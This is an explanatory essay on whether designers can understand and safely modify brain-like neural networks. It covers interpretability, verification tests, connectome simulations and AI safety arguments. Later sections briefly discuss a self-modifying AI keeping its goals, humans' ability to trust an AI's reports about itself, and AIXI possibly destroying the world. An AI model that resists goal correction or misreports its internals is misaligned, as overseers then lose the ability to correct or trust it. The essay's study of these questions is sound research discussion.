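# Can designers understand brain-like neural networks well enough to modify them safely?

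## What makes a network brain-like, and what a verified change requires

A brain-like neural network is an artificial network whose neurons, wiring or learning rule follow biology more closely than those of ordinary deep learning. Researchers build such networks partly to study real brains and partly for engineering reasons. Hamzaoui and Baghdadi (2025), in *Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules*, mention low energy use and better resistance to inputs that an attacker has altered. A designer who uses one will eventually want to correct it, perhaps by removing one unwanted behavior while leaving everything else unchanged. That requires a way to make the change and a way to check it. It is an open question how much either depends on understanding the network, and much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "understanding".

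### Neurons, weights and training

The artificial neuron dates from 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell as a logic device that either turns on or does not (Quanta Magazine, *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, 2025). The modern version is a small formula. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, which sets how much that connection counts, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function that acts roughly as a threshold. A network is many of these formulas feeding one another.

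Training sets the weights. In the standard case, which Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, lay out step by step, the builder supplies examples with the right answers attached. A loss function L measures how far the network's answers fall from the right ones, and a learning algorithm then shifts every weight w a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

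w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. After many rounds, the builder tests the network on examples it was not trained on. If it does well, it usually goes into use without anyone having chosen an individual weight.

### From loose inspiration to copied wiring

Ordinary deep networks, including large language models, take little from biology beyond the weighted sum and the threshold. Hamzaoui and Baghdadi describe two ways to make a network more brain-like. A designer can copy the brain's architecture and train it by standard methods, or keep a standard architecture and change the learning rule.

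Wiring is the simplest thing to change. Most artificial networks are dense, with each neuron connecting to all or nearly all of those in the next layer, whereas biological circuits are sparse and irregular. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models at OpenAI in which as few as one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They wanted networks that people could read, not ones that resembled a brain, so "brain-like" is a stretch, but the models do share sparse wiring with brains. Local wiring adds the restriction that neurons connect mainly to their neighbours. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, argue that this too would make networks easier to interpret.

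A larger step is to change the neuron. A spiking neuron sums its inputs over time and sends a pulse when it reaches a threshold. The usual model is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, whose voltage v obeys

dv/dt = (v₀ − v + g) / τ

where v₀ is the resting voltage, g is the recent input and τ says how slowly the voltage leaks away. In the fruit-fly simulation that Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, τ is 20 milliseconds. Once v climbs 7 millivolts above rest, the neuron fires, resets and ignores further input for 2.2 milliseconds. Timing therefore matters in a way it does not for the 1943 neuron: several inputs that arrive together may set off a pulse, while the same inputs spread over a tenth of a second leak away. It also makes training awkward. A pulse is all or nothing, so the slope ∂L/∂w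 in the training formula does not exist at the moment of firing, and engineers have to substitute a smooth approximation.

A network's learning rule can also be more or less brain-like. Backpropagation, the standard method of computing those slopes, sends error signals backward through the whole network using a mirror image of the forward weights, which few people think a brain could do. One alternative, feedback alignment, replaces the mirrored weights with fixed random numbers. Hamzaoui and Baghdadi used an automatic search to choose among several rules of this family for each layer, and reached 95.16 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and 60.51 per cent on the much harder ImageNet. Those were records for biologically inspired networks, which are still often less accurate and scale less well than networks trained with backpropagation.

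*NeuroTrain* (Caviglia, Marostica and colleagues, 2026) surveys other rules that are local in a stricter sense. Hebbian learning strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity refines this by taking firing order into account. The connection tends to strengthen if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and to weaken if it fires just after. Because these rules use only information already present at the connection, a builder can leave learning on after the system enters service. Below, "plasticity" means this change in connection strengths while the system is running.

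A builder can also skip training and copy the weights from an animal's connectome, a map of the neurons in its nervous system and the connections between them. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned one female fruit fly's connectome into a network of 172,433 spiking neurons, with connection strengths that follow the fly's synapse counts. The network steered a simulated body around obstacles to 95 per cent of the odour sources. Among other things, the connectome leaves out how each neuron behaves over time and how chemical signals modulate it.

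Neuromorphic hardware means chips or materials whose physical parts imitate neurons and synapses. Wang and colleagues, at Sandia National Laboratories, fitted a fly connectome of about 140,000 neurons onto 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. Their system is spiking, connectome-based and neuromorphic, but it has no plasticity because its weights never change. Loihi 2 is digital; with analogue chips, the designer also has to consider electrical noise. Since these features come in almost any combination, it is more useful to ask which parts of a particular system came from biology, and whether the builder knows what those parts do, than to ask whether the system is brain-like.

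### What the builder knows and what training produces

A network's builders know its architecture, learning rule and training data because they chose them. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Practitioners understand those lines and teach them to students. After training, the network consists of millions of weights. Anyone with the file can inspect every weight, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who could explain how the network distinguishes a cat from a dog. Gao and colleagues have since traced complete mechanisms in their sparse models, but for tasks about as simple as choosing the right closing quotation mark.

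*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) cites work in which researchers could predict as many as 95 per cent of a network's weights from the other 5 per cent. Lillicrap and Kording argue, in effect, that compressing a network does not explain it. Image classifiers of the time could not be compressed below roughly 100,000 free parameters, and people could not understand the compressed versions either. They attribute this to the fact that most of what a vision network stores is information about things in the world, such as balloons and dogs, which does not reduce to a few principles.

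Prediction opacity is not knowing which patterns in the world the finished network has encoded. Stein and Raidl add learning opacity, which is not knowing why the weights changed as they did during training. Even designers who can record every step face this problem. One source of it is that a small difference in the initial weights can grow into a large difference later. Two runs of the same training procedure may therefore produce networks that behave alike but differ internally, which biologists call degeneracy. An engineer who has worked out where one network stores something cannot assume that the other stores it in the same place.

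A connectome simulation is not trained, so training can't be what makes it hard to understand. But its builder did not choose the wiring, and has no design document or training objective to consult.

Lillicrap and Kording say that the training recipe is far more useful than the weights for changing a network later. That is plausible if the change is a new version of the system, since anyone with the recipe can change the data and train again. It is less convincing for a small repair, because the recipe does not show which other behaviours retraining will disturb.

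### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the field its usual vocabulary for describing what someone does and does not understand. He and Tomaso Poggio first proposed four "nearly independent" levels of description in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), but the version in common use has three. The computational level specifies the task and what would count as solving it. The algorithmic level specifies the representations and the procedure, and the implementation level identifies the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

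*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) revisits Marr's example of a cash register. The register's task is addition, so the order in which a cashier rings up the goods doesn't affect the total. Its algorithm might be to add column by column and carry. Its implementation might be gears or transistors, and a person could know all about the gears without realising that the machine adds.

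For trained networks, the middle level, the algorithm, is the one that is missing. People can inspect the weights and the chip, and Ku and colleagues note that people also know the training objective exactly, because they wrote it, while the algorithm emerges from training. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that until somebody has interpreted a trained network, an "algorithmic" description of it can only restate its arithmetic, which is accurate but doesn't help anyone understand the network.

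In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012), Poggio added learning and evolution above the original levels. He observed that someone who knows how a skill is learned can reproduce it in a machine without knowing what algorithm the machine ends up using. Brain-like design often proceeds this way. Spiking neurons and neuromorphic chips belong to the implementation level, and Hebbian rules belong to the learning level. A designer can copy all of them faithfully and still be unable to describe the algorithm the network uses.

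### Predicting, explaining and controlling

In practice people claim to understand a system when they can do any of three rather different things with it.

Designers may be able to predict how a network will behave without looking at its weights. Language models are trained to guess the next word, and from that fact alone one group of researchers expected them to do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that should be irrelevant. Ku and colleagues report the result for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent of the time when the answer was 29.

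Designers may be able to explain a network's behaviour through mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the causal role of its internal parts. Gao and colleagues examined how one of their sparse models decides whether a list in computer code needs one closing bracket or two. They found that it detects opening brackets, averages the detections over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Work like this depends on localisation, which means assigning a function to a particular part. Researchers usually check the assignment with a lesion, called ablation in machine learning, in which they remove or silence the part and see what fails. Mixed coding makes localisation harder because a neuron that helps represent several different things has no single function to assign. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it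 has neurons.

Designers may also be able to control a network without fully understanding it. Surgeons use deep brain stimulation to change how a patient's brain behaves, though no one has a full account of the circuits involved. Seet and colleagues distinguish controllability from interpretability. They define controllability as the ability to change a system's behaviour reliably from outside, with or without an explanation of how it works, and they regard it as weaker than interpretability and easier to attain. Under their definition, the change must also be targeted. Someone has to check this separately, because a successful change in behaviour does not show that only the target was affected.

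### Four tests for a change

Suppose a car's neural network brakes for pedestrians, but also for shadows on the road. To stop it braking for shadows, the engineers find a group of neurons that respond to shadows and silence them. The car then drives through the next shadow without braking. Have they fixed the problem?

A verified modification is a deliberate change whose designer can show that it has its intended effect and no unacceptable others, over a stated range of inputs and time. It has to pass four tests:

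1. The target behaviour changes.
2. Other specified behaviour does not.
3. Both of these hold on inputs that nobody tried.
4. Both still hold after further learning.

The smooth drive is evidence only for the first. To go further, the engineers need a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do, which is hard to write. For example, "Ignore shadows, brake for pedestrians" leaves open what the car should do about a pedestrian standing in a shadow. If the silenced neurons also helped to detect people in dark clothes, the repair has a side effect (a change in behaviour that the designer did not intend) that a quick check with brightly dressed volunteers would miss.

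This kind of spillover already occurs in connectome simulations. In one version of their simulated fly, Minnick and colleagues scaled down one class of connection to make odour responses more lifelike, then trained the fly against one odour by weakening certain synapses. The response to an untrained odour that shared none of the trained odour's five input channels still fell by 13 to 28 per cent as much as the response to the trained odour. When the two odours shared three channels, the figure was 70 to 96 per cent. Real flies generalise in a similar way, so whether this is a fault depends on the response specified for the second odour.

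An explanation of how a network works is especially useful for predicting its behavior on inputs that nobody has tried. Gao and colleagues knew that their model averages over the text, so they predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model produce the wrong bracket. Their tests on long lists confirmed this. Without the explanation, they might have tested only short lists and missed the failure. An engineer without an explanation can sample inputs widely or attempt formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification for every input in a stated range.

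Further learning can undo a repair, a problem that a network with frozen weights doesn't have until its next update. Suppose the car's network is still running a Hebbian rule. Pedestrians cast shadows, so every correct stop for a pedestrian on a sunny day activates shadow-detecting neurons and braking neurons together, and the rule strengthens any connection that remains between them. If the repair only weakened that connection, a summer of good driving could restore it without anyone making a mistake.

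How much designers need to understand depends partly on the change. To cap the car's speed at 50 kilometres an hour, an engineer can put a limiter between the network and the motor without examining the network's weights. Stopping the car from braking at shadows requires either some knowledge of what shadows and pedestrians have in common inside the network or a great deal of testing. Teaching the car to give way to whoever seems to be in a hurry would require a specification that nobody knows how to write.

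The evidence needed to verify a change also depends on how much harm an error would do. If the modified car has a chance p of failing to brake correctly in each test scene with pedestrians, its chance of passing n scenes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So 3,000 scenes without a failure rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand or higher at 95 per cent confidence, provided the test scenes resemble the ones the car will meet. They do not rule out a rate of one in two thousand. That rate may be acceptable for a warehouse cart that moves at walking pace and stops when its bumper touches something, but a fleet of cars that meets a million pedestrians a day would fail to brake correctly for about 500 of them.

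## The argument that copying the brain leaves designers without understanding

Some writers on AI safety think the brain is a bad thing to copy, even if the copy works. Their worry is about how little the builders may know when they have finished. The argument has three premises:

1. Builders can copy a working design without knowing why it works.
2. Builders who do not know why a system works cannot foresee what a change to it will do.
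3. Testing alone cannot make up for that.

If all three premises hold, a team could build a capable brain-like system and then be unable to make a verified modification to it. The first premise is only about what can happen, since a team that copies the brain might go on to study the copy until it understands it. So the argument supports at most the claim that copying, unlike some other ways of building a system, does not force people to understand it along the way.

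### Copied designs and derived designs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, set out much of this argument in a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He started from Rice's theorem (1953), which says that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program computes a given function, even one as simple as multiplication. Engineers can still make chips that multiply reliably, because they choose a design they understand and show that it multiplies, rather than having to analyze an arbitrary one. Civil engineers likewise choose a bridge design whose strength they can calculate, then add a safety margin.

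Rice's theorem does not cover a network of fixed size with inputs of limited precision, because someone could in principle try every input. In practice, there are too many inputs to try. A chip that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and checking a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years. Engineers who know how the circuit forms partial products and adds them up can prove it correct without trying every pair. Someone who had copied the circuit from a photograph would have an identical chip but would not know where to start the proof.

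Yudkowsky feared that researchers would arrive at AI by gradually accumulating algorithms that happened to work, without a deep understanding of the whole. He called neural networks opaque and hard to make transparent, and he compared early hopes for networks trained by backpropagation to alchemy. That comparison underestimated such networks, which now underlie the leading AI systems. But their success is good evidence for the first premise, because engineers achieved it without the understanding he thought they should have.

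Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, applied the point to brains in a 2014 article for The Conversation. By "neuromorphic AI" he meant a system that borrows the brain's computational principles without all the biological detail, whatever chip it runs on. He preferred a design that programmers derive from mathematics. He compared the two approaches to taking an exam, where a student who works out the answers probably understands more than one who copies a classmate's. His objection extended beyond copying the brain to brute-force methods, such as running genetic algorithms on enormous computers, because computing power can then substitute for insight.

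Bostrom also mentioned AIXI, a compact mathematical definition of an agent that would be superintelligent if it had a physically impossible amount of computing power. As far as he could tell, it would destroy the world. AIXI is about as far from a copied brain as a design can be. Its clarity does not make it safe, but it does let people see the danger on paper before anyone builds the agent.

Eth (2017) compared three routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities: designing it from scratch, borrowing loosely from the brain, and emulating a particular person's brain in a computer. Bostrom had ranked loose borrowing as the least safe, partly because it would be messier than a design from scratch. It may seem odd that emulation ranks as safer, since it copies the brain most closely. LessWrong's *Neuromorphic AI*, a reference entry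 on a forum for AI safety, defines the loosely copied kind as AI whose creators need not understand it any further than simulating it requires, and that is at least as true of an emulation.

Emulation is attractive because the copied person has a track record. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Eth thought it was probably the best path, especially if the person was unusually moral. But the record covers only the person as copied, so once somebody edits the emulation, the edited version has no record and the three premises apply again. Emulation research may also produce neuromorphic AI before anyone achieves a faithful copy. Bostrom expected this, and *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of his book on the subject, describes that outcome as probably bad.

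The simulated flies that find odours with wiring copied from a real fly also support the first premise, at least for simple behaviour. The premise would be less plausible if copy after copy failed until researchers figured out what its parts did. Anyone who copies only some of a brain's details needs some theory of which ones matter, so designers rarely lack understanding entirely.

### Foreseeing a change, and testing it

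The second premise is too strong. People can often predict how a change will affect something they don't understand if they have made similar changes before. Farmers bred heavier cattle for centuries without knowing any genetics. An essay from the Future of Life Institute gives the example of Edward Jenner, who developed a smallpox vaccine in the 1790s, before anyone had discovered viruses. His example is a fair reply to the claim that opaque things are never safe to use, but a weaker reply to the claim that they can't be modified safely. Jenner's vaccine worked more or less as he found it, and its success didn't show him how to alter it to prevent measles.

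A weaker, more defensible version is that people without an explanation can predict the effects of changes similar to ones they have already tried, and that an explanation lets them predict the effects of less familiar changes. Researchers could test this by giving two teams the same network, one with an account of its mechanism and the other with only a record of its behaviour and past edits. Both teams would predict the side effects of a hundred new edits before anyone made them. If the second team did as well as the first, that would be evidence against the premise. If it did well only on familiar kinds of edit, the result would fit the weaker version.

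Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discussed the third premise in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013). He described what he took to be a common view among engineers, without fully endorsing it. On this view, testing a black box gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, but seeing inside the system gives people more ways to check it. He thought the human brain was mostly a black box, and that a brain emulation built at that time would have been one too, even though anyone could have inspected every bit of it on a computer. Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly in *What I Think, If Not Why* that testing is not enough to guarantee an AI's values.

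Tests can miss a flaw in the training data if they share it. In an old and possibly apocryphal story, researchers trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks using 100 photographs, then tested it on 100 more that they had held back. It got every one right. When the US Army tried it on other photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forests on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Testing it on another thousand photographs taken on the same days would not have revealed this, but examining what the network was responding to might have.

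A finite set of tests can cover a whole range of inputs if engineers can prove that a network's output changes by no more than a certain amount between neighbouring inputs. Such proofs for large networks would weaken the third premise. Evidence that edited systems repeatedly pass thorough tests and then fail in use would strengthen it, if engineers would have foreseen the failures with an explanation of how the systems work.

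### Learned contents and written drives

Designers who copied the brain would understand some parts of it better than others. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives the most detailed account of which parts they would understand in a revised series, introduced in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026). *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) explains that he divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out with almost no knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives, such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry.

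In a brain-like AGI, the drives would become a reward function, which is code that scores what happens to the system. Programmers would write this function and could design it however they liked, but nobody would write the contents of the learning subsystem.

Byrnes argues that all human desires, including the desire for justice, trace back to the steering part. One reason he gives is that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate aggression, and others that orchestrate parenting. Another is that MuZero, a program that learns to play games, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. The claim that the cortex starts nearly blank is controversial, and many evolutionary psychologists believe that it has built-in modules. If they are right, a close copy of a brain would also contain a good deal that came from evolution rather than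 from its designers or its own learning.

A toy example shows why someone can know the learning algorithm and still not know what a system has learned. Suppose a household robot earns a reward r of 1 when its owner smiles and 0 otherwise. For each thing it can do, it stores a value V, which starts at zero, and after every try it makes the update

V(new) = V(old) + 0.1 × (r − V(old))

In one home the owner smiles whenever the robot puts things away. After 20 smiles the value of putting things away is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. In another home the owner smiles at any floor that looks clear, and the robot happens to start by sweeping everything under the sofa. After 20 smiles the value of sweeping things under the sofa is also about 0.88. The two robots run the same code with the same reward function, so studying the code would not reveal the difference, which came from their homes. Each value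 in this toy example has a label, but Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to have millions of unlabeled entries.

The reward function is therefore the part that designers can modify with some understanding. They can find the line that rewards smiles and delete it, but it is harder to foresee how the robot will then behave. The value of sweeping things under the sofa is still 0.88 on the morning after the deletion, and it takes 21 more sweeps without reward to bring it below 0.1. The robot also starts to lose any good habits it had learned from smiles. Although the designers know exactly what they changed in the code, they still have to run all four tests of a verified modification on the robot's behaviour.

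Choosing the right drives is also an unsolved problem. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* reports that Byrnes proposes leaving the adult learning subsystem alone because it is too complex to understand directly. Researchers would instead reverse-engineer the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions, edit them and install them in the AGI. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses how those drives might be transferred into source code. This plan is more useful for building a system than for repairing one that has been learning for ten years.

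People would want to read the learned part to make that repair, but Byrnes gives four reasons not to count on being able to. Some of what a system learns may be impossible to describe, like the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charming. People would also have millions of entries to understand. The system would keep changing, so its builders would have to keep pausing it to look again. And a firm that kept pausing might lose to a careless competitor that did not.

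As for the second problem, one person spending ten minutes on each entry would take about 83 working years to read a million entries. That is expensive but possible for a large company, and much less of an obstacle if software does the reading. The third problem is more serious because even a complete explanation goes out of date.

 Byrnes has no objection to interpretability as one part of a plan, only to relying on it alone.

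### Whether the brain or the learning makes a system opaque

Systems that don't copy the brain can also be hard to understand. Large language models are an example, since they take little from biology. Programs that evolve by mutation and selection are another, though they consist of ordinary code with no neurons. Muehlhauser quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says that these programs are often long and full of irrelevant parts, and that finding the core that produces the result can be almost impossible.

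Brain-like parts can also be perfectly clear. Take the leaky neuron from the fly simulation, which fires at 7 millivolts above rest and has a time constant of 20 milliseconds. Suppose a designer gives it two inputs, and a pulse on either one raises the voltage at once by 4 millivolts. A single pulse will not fire it. If a second pulse arrives t milliseconds after the first, the voltage reaches

4e^(−t/20) + 4

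which is 7 or more only when t is below about 5.8. The neuron therefore detects pairs of pulses less than 5.8 milliseconds apart. To widen the window to 10 milliseconds, the designer raises each step to 4.36 millivolts, and can work out beforehand that a lone pulse will still have no effect.

| System | Brain-like? | Where its contents came from | Can its builders explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-pulse detector | Yes | A designer | Yes |
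| Large spiking network after training | Yes | Training | Mostly not |
| Large language model | Barely | Training | Mostly not |
| Evolved program | No | Mutation and selection | Often not |
| Fly connectome simulation | Yes | A fly's evolution and growth | Mostly not |
| 100,000 hand-written rules | No | Programmers | Perhaps not |

In these cases, opacity is associated with size and with contents that nobody chose, rather than with resemblance to the brain. The last row is Muehlhauser's own caveat to the view he was presenting. A logical system with 200 rules might be clearer than a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables linked by probabilities) with 200 nodes, but he was unsure that this would hold with 100,000 of each. People can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability of a statement, which they cannot necessarily do with the logical system. He also wondered how much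 of a system's transparency comes from the tools people use to inspect it.

Byrnes compares plasticity to the changeable variables in any computer program, such as the one that tracks a player's health in a video game. That number changes constantly, but it is easy to understand because a programmer decided what it stands for.

This somewhat weakens Bostrom's ranking. He compared brain-like AI with a design derived from mathematics, but builders adopted ordinary deep learning instead, and the exam-copying objection applies to that too. The three premises give little reason to prefer a language model to a brain-like network of the same size. Researchers could test whether brain-like features make a network somewhat harder or easier to understand by training both kinds of network to the same accuracy on the same task and comparing how much of each they can explain for the same effort. Byrnes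 calls this comparison a red herring, since his four problems arise either way. He is right that it doesn't settle whether interpretability will be enough, but it would still help a designer who has to choose between the two.

### Predicting a brain-like system from its likeness to people

*Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017) is the most direct reply to Bostrom. In it, Jilk, Herd and colleagues reject the claim that neuromorphic AGI is more dangerous than other kinds. They argue that verification is intractable for every kind, because the real world is unpredictable and no computation can settle in advance whether each possible action is acceptable. Randall O'Reilly, one of the four authors, also accepts that the cortex learns from scratch, so the disagreement is not about what the learning part is like.

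If that is correct, a derived design loses its main advantage, but changes to a brain-like design become no easier to verify. Feasibility also depends on how much people try to verify, since a proof about one limited property may be feasible even if a proof of general good behaviour is not. Yudkowsky's bridge-builders prove that the bridge holds 30 tons, not that nothing bad will ever happen on it. Engineers already limit verification in this way. In one well-known industrial project that Muehlhauser cites, they applied formal methods to only about a tenth of the system.

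Jilk and colleagues also argue that designers can reason about a system built on the brain's essential computations as if it were a person. They consider such a system an exception, because reasoning about machines this way is usually a mistake. Yudkowsky spent much of his chapter warning against it, on the grounds that possible minds vary enormously. Psychologists know a lot about how people behave, and designers could use that knowledge to anticipate trouble. Designers could also copy specific safeguards from people. For example, human drives fade once satisfied, and a reward that fades in the same way might stop a system from pursuing one goal without limit.

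Knowledge of human beings would be a real but limited substitute for mechanistic explanation. Its value depends on how closely the system resembles a human, and modification can reduce that resemblance. It helps designers predict a system with human drives, but it helps less once they have removed fear of death or doubled the strength of curiosity, since no such people exist to study. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* raises a related doubt, that a loose copy may lack the safeguards an exact copy would keep. One of the four authors has since come to think the framing is inadequate, because human social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer and because people behave less well outside the societies that keep them in check.

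Researchers could test the second premise by having psychologists predict how a brain-like system will respond to changes in its drives, and measuring how quickly their accuracy falls as the changes get larger. If accuracy fell slowly, the premise would be weaker for brain-like systems than for any others.

### When the designer is an AI system

The designer could also be an AI system that modifies itself or builds its successor. Yudkowsky thought that this called for a much higher standard of checking, because the AI might make a mistake in the process. An AI that can rewrite its own goals would not necessarily choose to do so. Yudkowsky would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die, and an AI could have the same sort of reason to keep its goals.

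The risk of accidentally shifting a system's goals adds up over many modifications. If each modification has a one in a thousand chance of shifting them, the chance that the goals survive a thousand modifications is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Tests that only rule out failure rates above one in a thousand may seem adequate for a single repair, but they are far too weak for a system that will be modified a thousand times.

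Yudkowsky based his proposal for a better approach on how engineers verify a chip with 155 million transistors. A person chooses the next intermediate result to aim for, a complex program finds a formal proof of it, and a simple program checks every step, so a proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. In 2008 neither people nor programs could do this alone. He suggested that an AI might combine both abilities and so keep its goals knowably stable through a long series of changes. AI systems have since become much better at finding proofs, so that part of the idea looks more realistic now.

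It is less clear what the AI would prove. A chip's specification is that its output must equal the product of its inputs. A brain-like AI of the kind Byrnes describes has a written reward function, and it could prove that its successor contains the same one. But the robots with the smiling owners also had the same reward function. Such a system's goals are largely in its learned contents, and access to its own source code would not help it read them, just as having a brain does not teach a person neuroscience. An AI might read those contents faster than people could, which would ease the problem of scale, but people would then need grounds for trusting its account.

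A 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute proposed avoiding this problem by improving AI through many separate services, rather than through a single opaque agent that rewrites itself. Each service would do part of the research and development, guided by concrete human goals. People could inspect changes between steps before they take effect, though they would still need to know what to look for.

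## What theory says about reading single neurons

There is no general mathematical reason why a single neuron should mean anything. Still, the engineers who wanted the car to stop braking at shadows began by finding the neurons that respond to shadows, and neuroscientists have long worked the same way. In 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular angle.

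### Changes that leave the computation alone

Suppose two neurons in the middle of the car's network carry two factors: a, how near the closest object is, and b, how bright the scene is. One neuron's activity equals a, the other's equals b, and the next layer takes weighted sums of the two. Someone could replace them with a pair of neurons whose activities are

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (b − a)/√2

This rotates the code by 45 degrees. No information disappears, since a = (u − v)/√2 and b = (u + v)/√2, and the next layer can make up for the rotation by adjusting its weights. More generally, if h lists the activities, W holds the next layer's weights and R is any rotation, then

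(W R⁻¹)(R h) = W h

Both networks give the same output for every possible input, so no behavioural test can distinguish them. But in the rotated network, neither neuron stands for nearness or brightness.

Rescaling and reordering neurons also leave a network's output unchanged, but only rotation spoils the labels. Doubling a neuron's activity and halving its outgoing weights just makes it look more active, and swapping two neurons along with all their connections just changes where an engineer would find them. Rotation is more restricted in networks that apply a threshold to every neuron, because thresholding the rotated activities gives a different result from thresholding the original ones. But many networks have stages that only add up their inputs, where this restriction doesn't apply.

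Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that biological constraints remove these freedoms. Spikes and strong synapses use energy, which limits how far a neuron can scale up its activity or its weights. Firing rates can't be negative, which restricts rotation. Long connections take up space, so neurons with similar responses end up near one another instead of in an arbitrary order. If Whittington and Dorrell are right, single-neuron responses in a brain are good evidence about the algorithm it uses.

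### Why mixing costs energy

Suppose a and b are independent and equally likely to have any value from −1 to 1. Each neuron needs an offset just large enough to keep its firing rate from going negative. In the separate code, the neurons fire at a + 1 and b + 1. Since a and b average zero, the mean total activity is 2. In the rotated code, u falls to −√2 when a and b are both −1, and v can go equally low, so each neuron needs an offset of √2 and the mean total activity is 2.83.

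Smaller rotations need a smaller offset, but still a larger one than the separate code needs. Rotating by an angle θ requires an offset of cos θ + sin θ per neuron, which is 1.16 at 10 degrees and stays above 1 until 90 degrees. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for any number of independent factors. It measures energy as mean squared activity, which is 2.67 for the separate code above and 4.67 for the rotated one. Among linear codes whose activity varies by the same total amount, those that use the least energy never give a neuron more than one factor.

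In the separate code, a designer can remove the network's sense of nearness by silencing one neuron. The next layer then always reads a as −1 but still reads b correctly. In the rotated code, silencing the u neuron damages both readings. For example, when a is 1 and b is −1, the next layer reads them as 0 and −2, and −2 isn't a possible brightness.

The edit is still possible when the code mixes factors. If the designer sets both neurons in the rotated code to the average of the two, the next layer always reads a as zero and still reads b exactly. But the designer has to know how the code mixes the factors, which is hard to discover by looking at one neuron at a time. Even when factors are coded separately, one factor may be spread across several neurons. Whittington and colleagues point out that four copies of a neuron, each with half the activity and half the outgoing weight, do the same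 job for the same energy. Silencing one copy removes only a quarter of the signal.

### When the same pressure favours mixing

Suppose now that a and b are never extreme together, so that |a| + |b| ≤ 1. Each can still reach −1, so the separate code still uses 2 units of energy. But a + b never falls below −1, so u never falls below −0.71, and the same is true of v. The rotated code uses only 1.41 units, so the pressure to save energy now favours mixing.

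Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out exactly when this happens in linear networks. For two uncorrelated factors, a and b, that each run from −1 to 1, plot every training example as a point, stretch a rubber band around the points, and draw a circle of radius 1 around the centre. If the circle fits inside the band, the most efficient code uses separate neurons for each factor. If the band cuts across the circle, at least some neurons mix the factors. Data that fill the whole square pass this test, and still pass with the corners trimmed, as long as |a| + |b| can exceed 1.41 at each corner. For correlated factors, the circle usually becomes an ellipse. Even correlated factors need not mix if the data include every combination of extreme values.

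In one test by Dorrell and colleagues, removing a single data point turned a separate code into a mixed one. The proof doesn't cover nonlinear networks, but they showed a similar pattern in experiments. They trained nonlinear networks on images with one lit pixel to report which region the pixel was in and where in that region it lay. With a penalty on energy use and non-negative activity, the networks kept the two answers in separate neurons. The networks increasingly mixed the answers as the researchers removed extreme combinations of region and position from the data, but not when they removed the combinations along the diagonal instead.

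If the car's engineers have no scenes in which something is very close and the road is very dark, that missing combination pushes the network towards mixing nearness with brightness. Those are the scenes in which the engineers most need to know what the network will do. They can collect such scenes, which is one of the theory's few practical recommendations. But 20 factors have over a million combinations of extremes, and the engineers would have to know beforehand what the factors were.

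The same effect may occur in rodents, whose grid cells fire at regularly spaced locations as the animal moves. In one experiment the pattern warped towards rewards, and in another it did not. The animals whose grids warped repeatedly ran the same routes between rewards, so place and reward no longer varied freely. Whittington and colleagues reproduced this in a model, where the grids warped if objects always stayed in the same places but not if the objects moved.

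### How far the proof reaches

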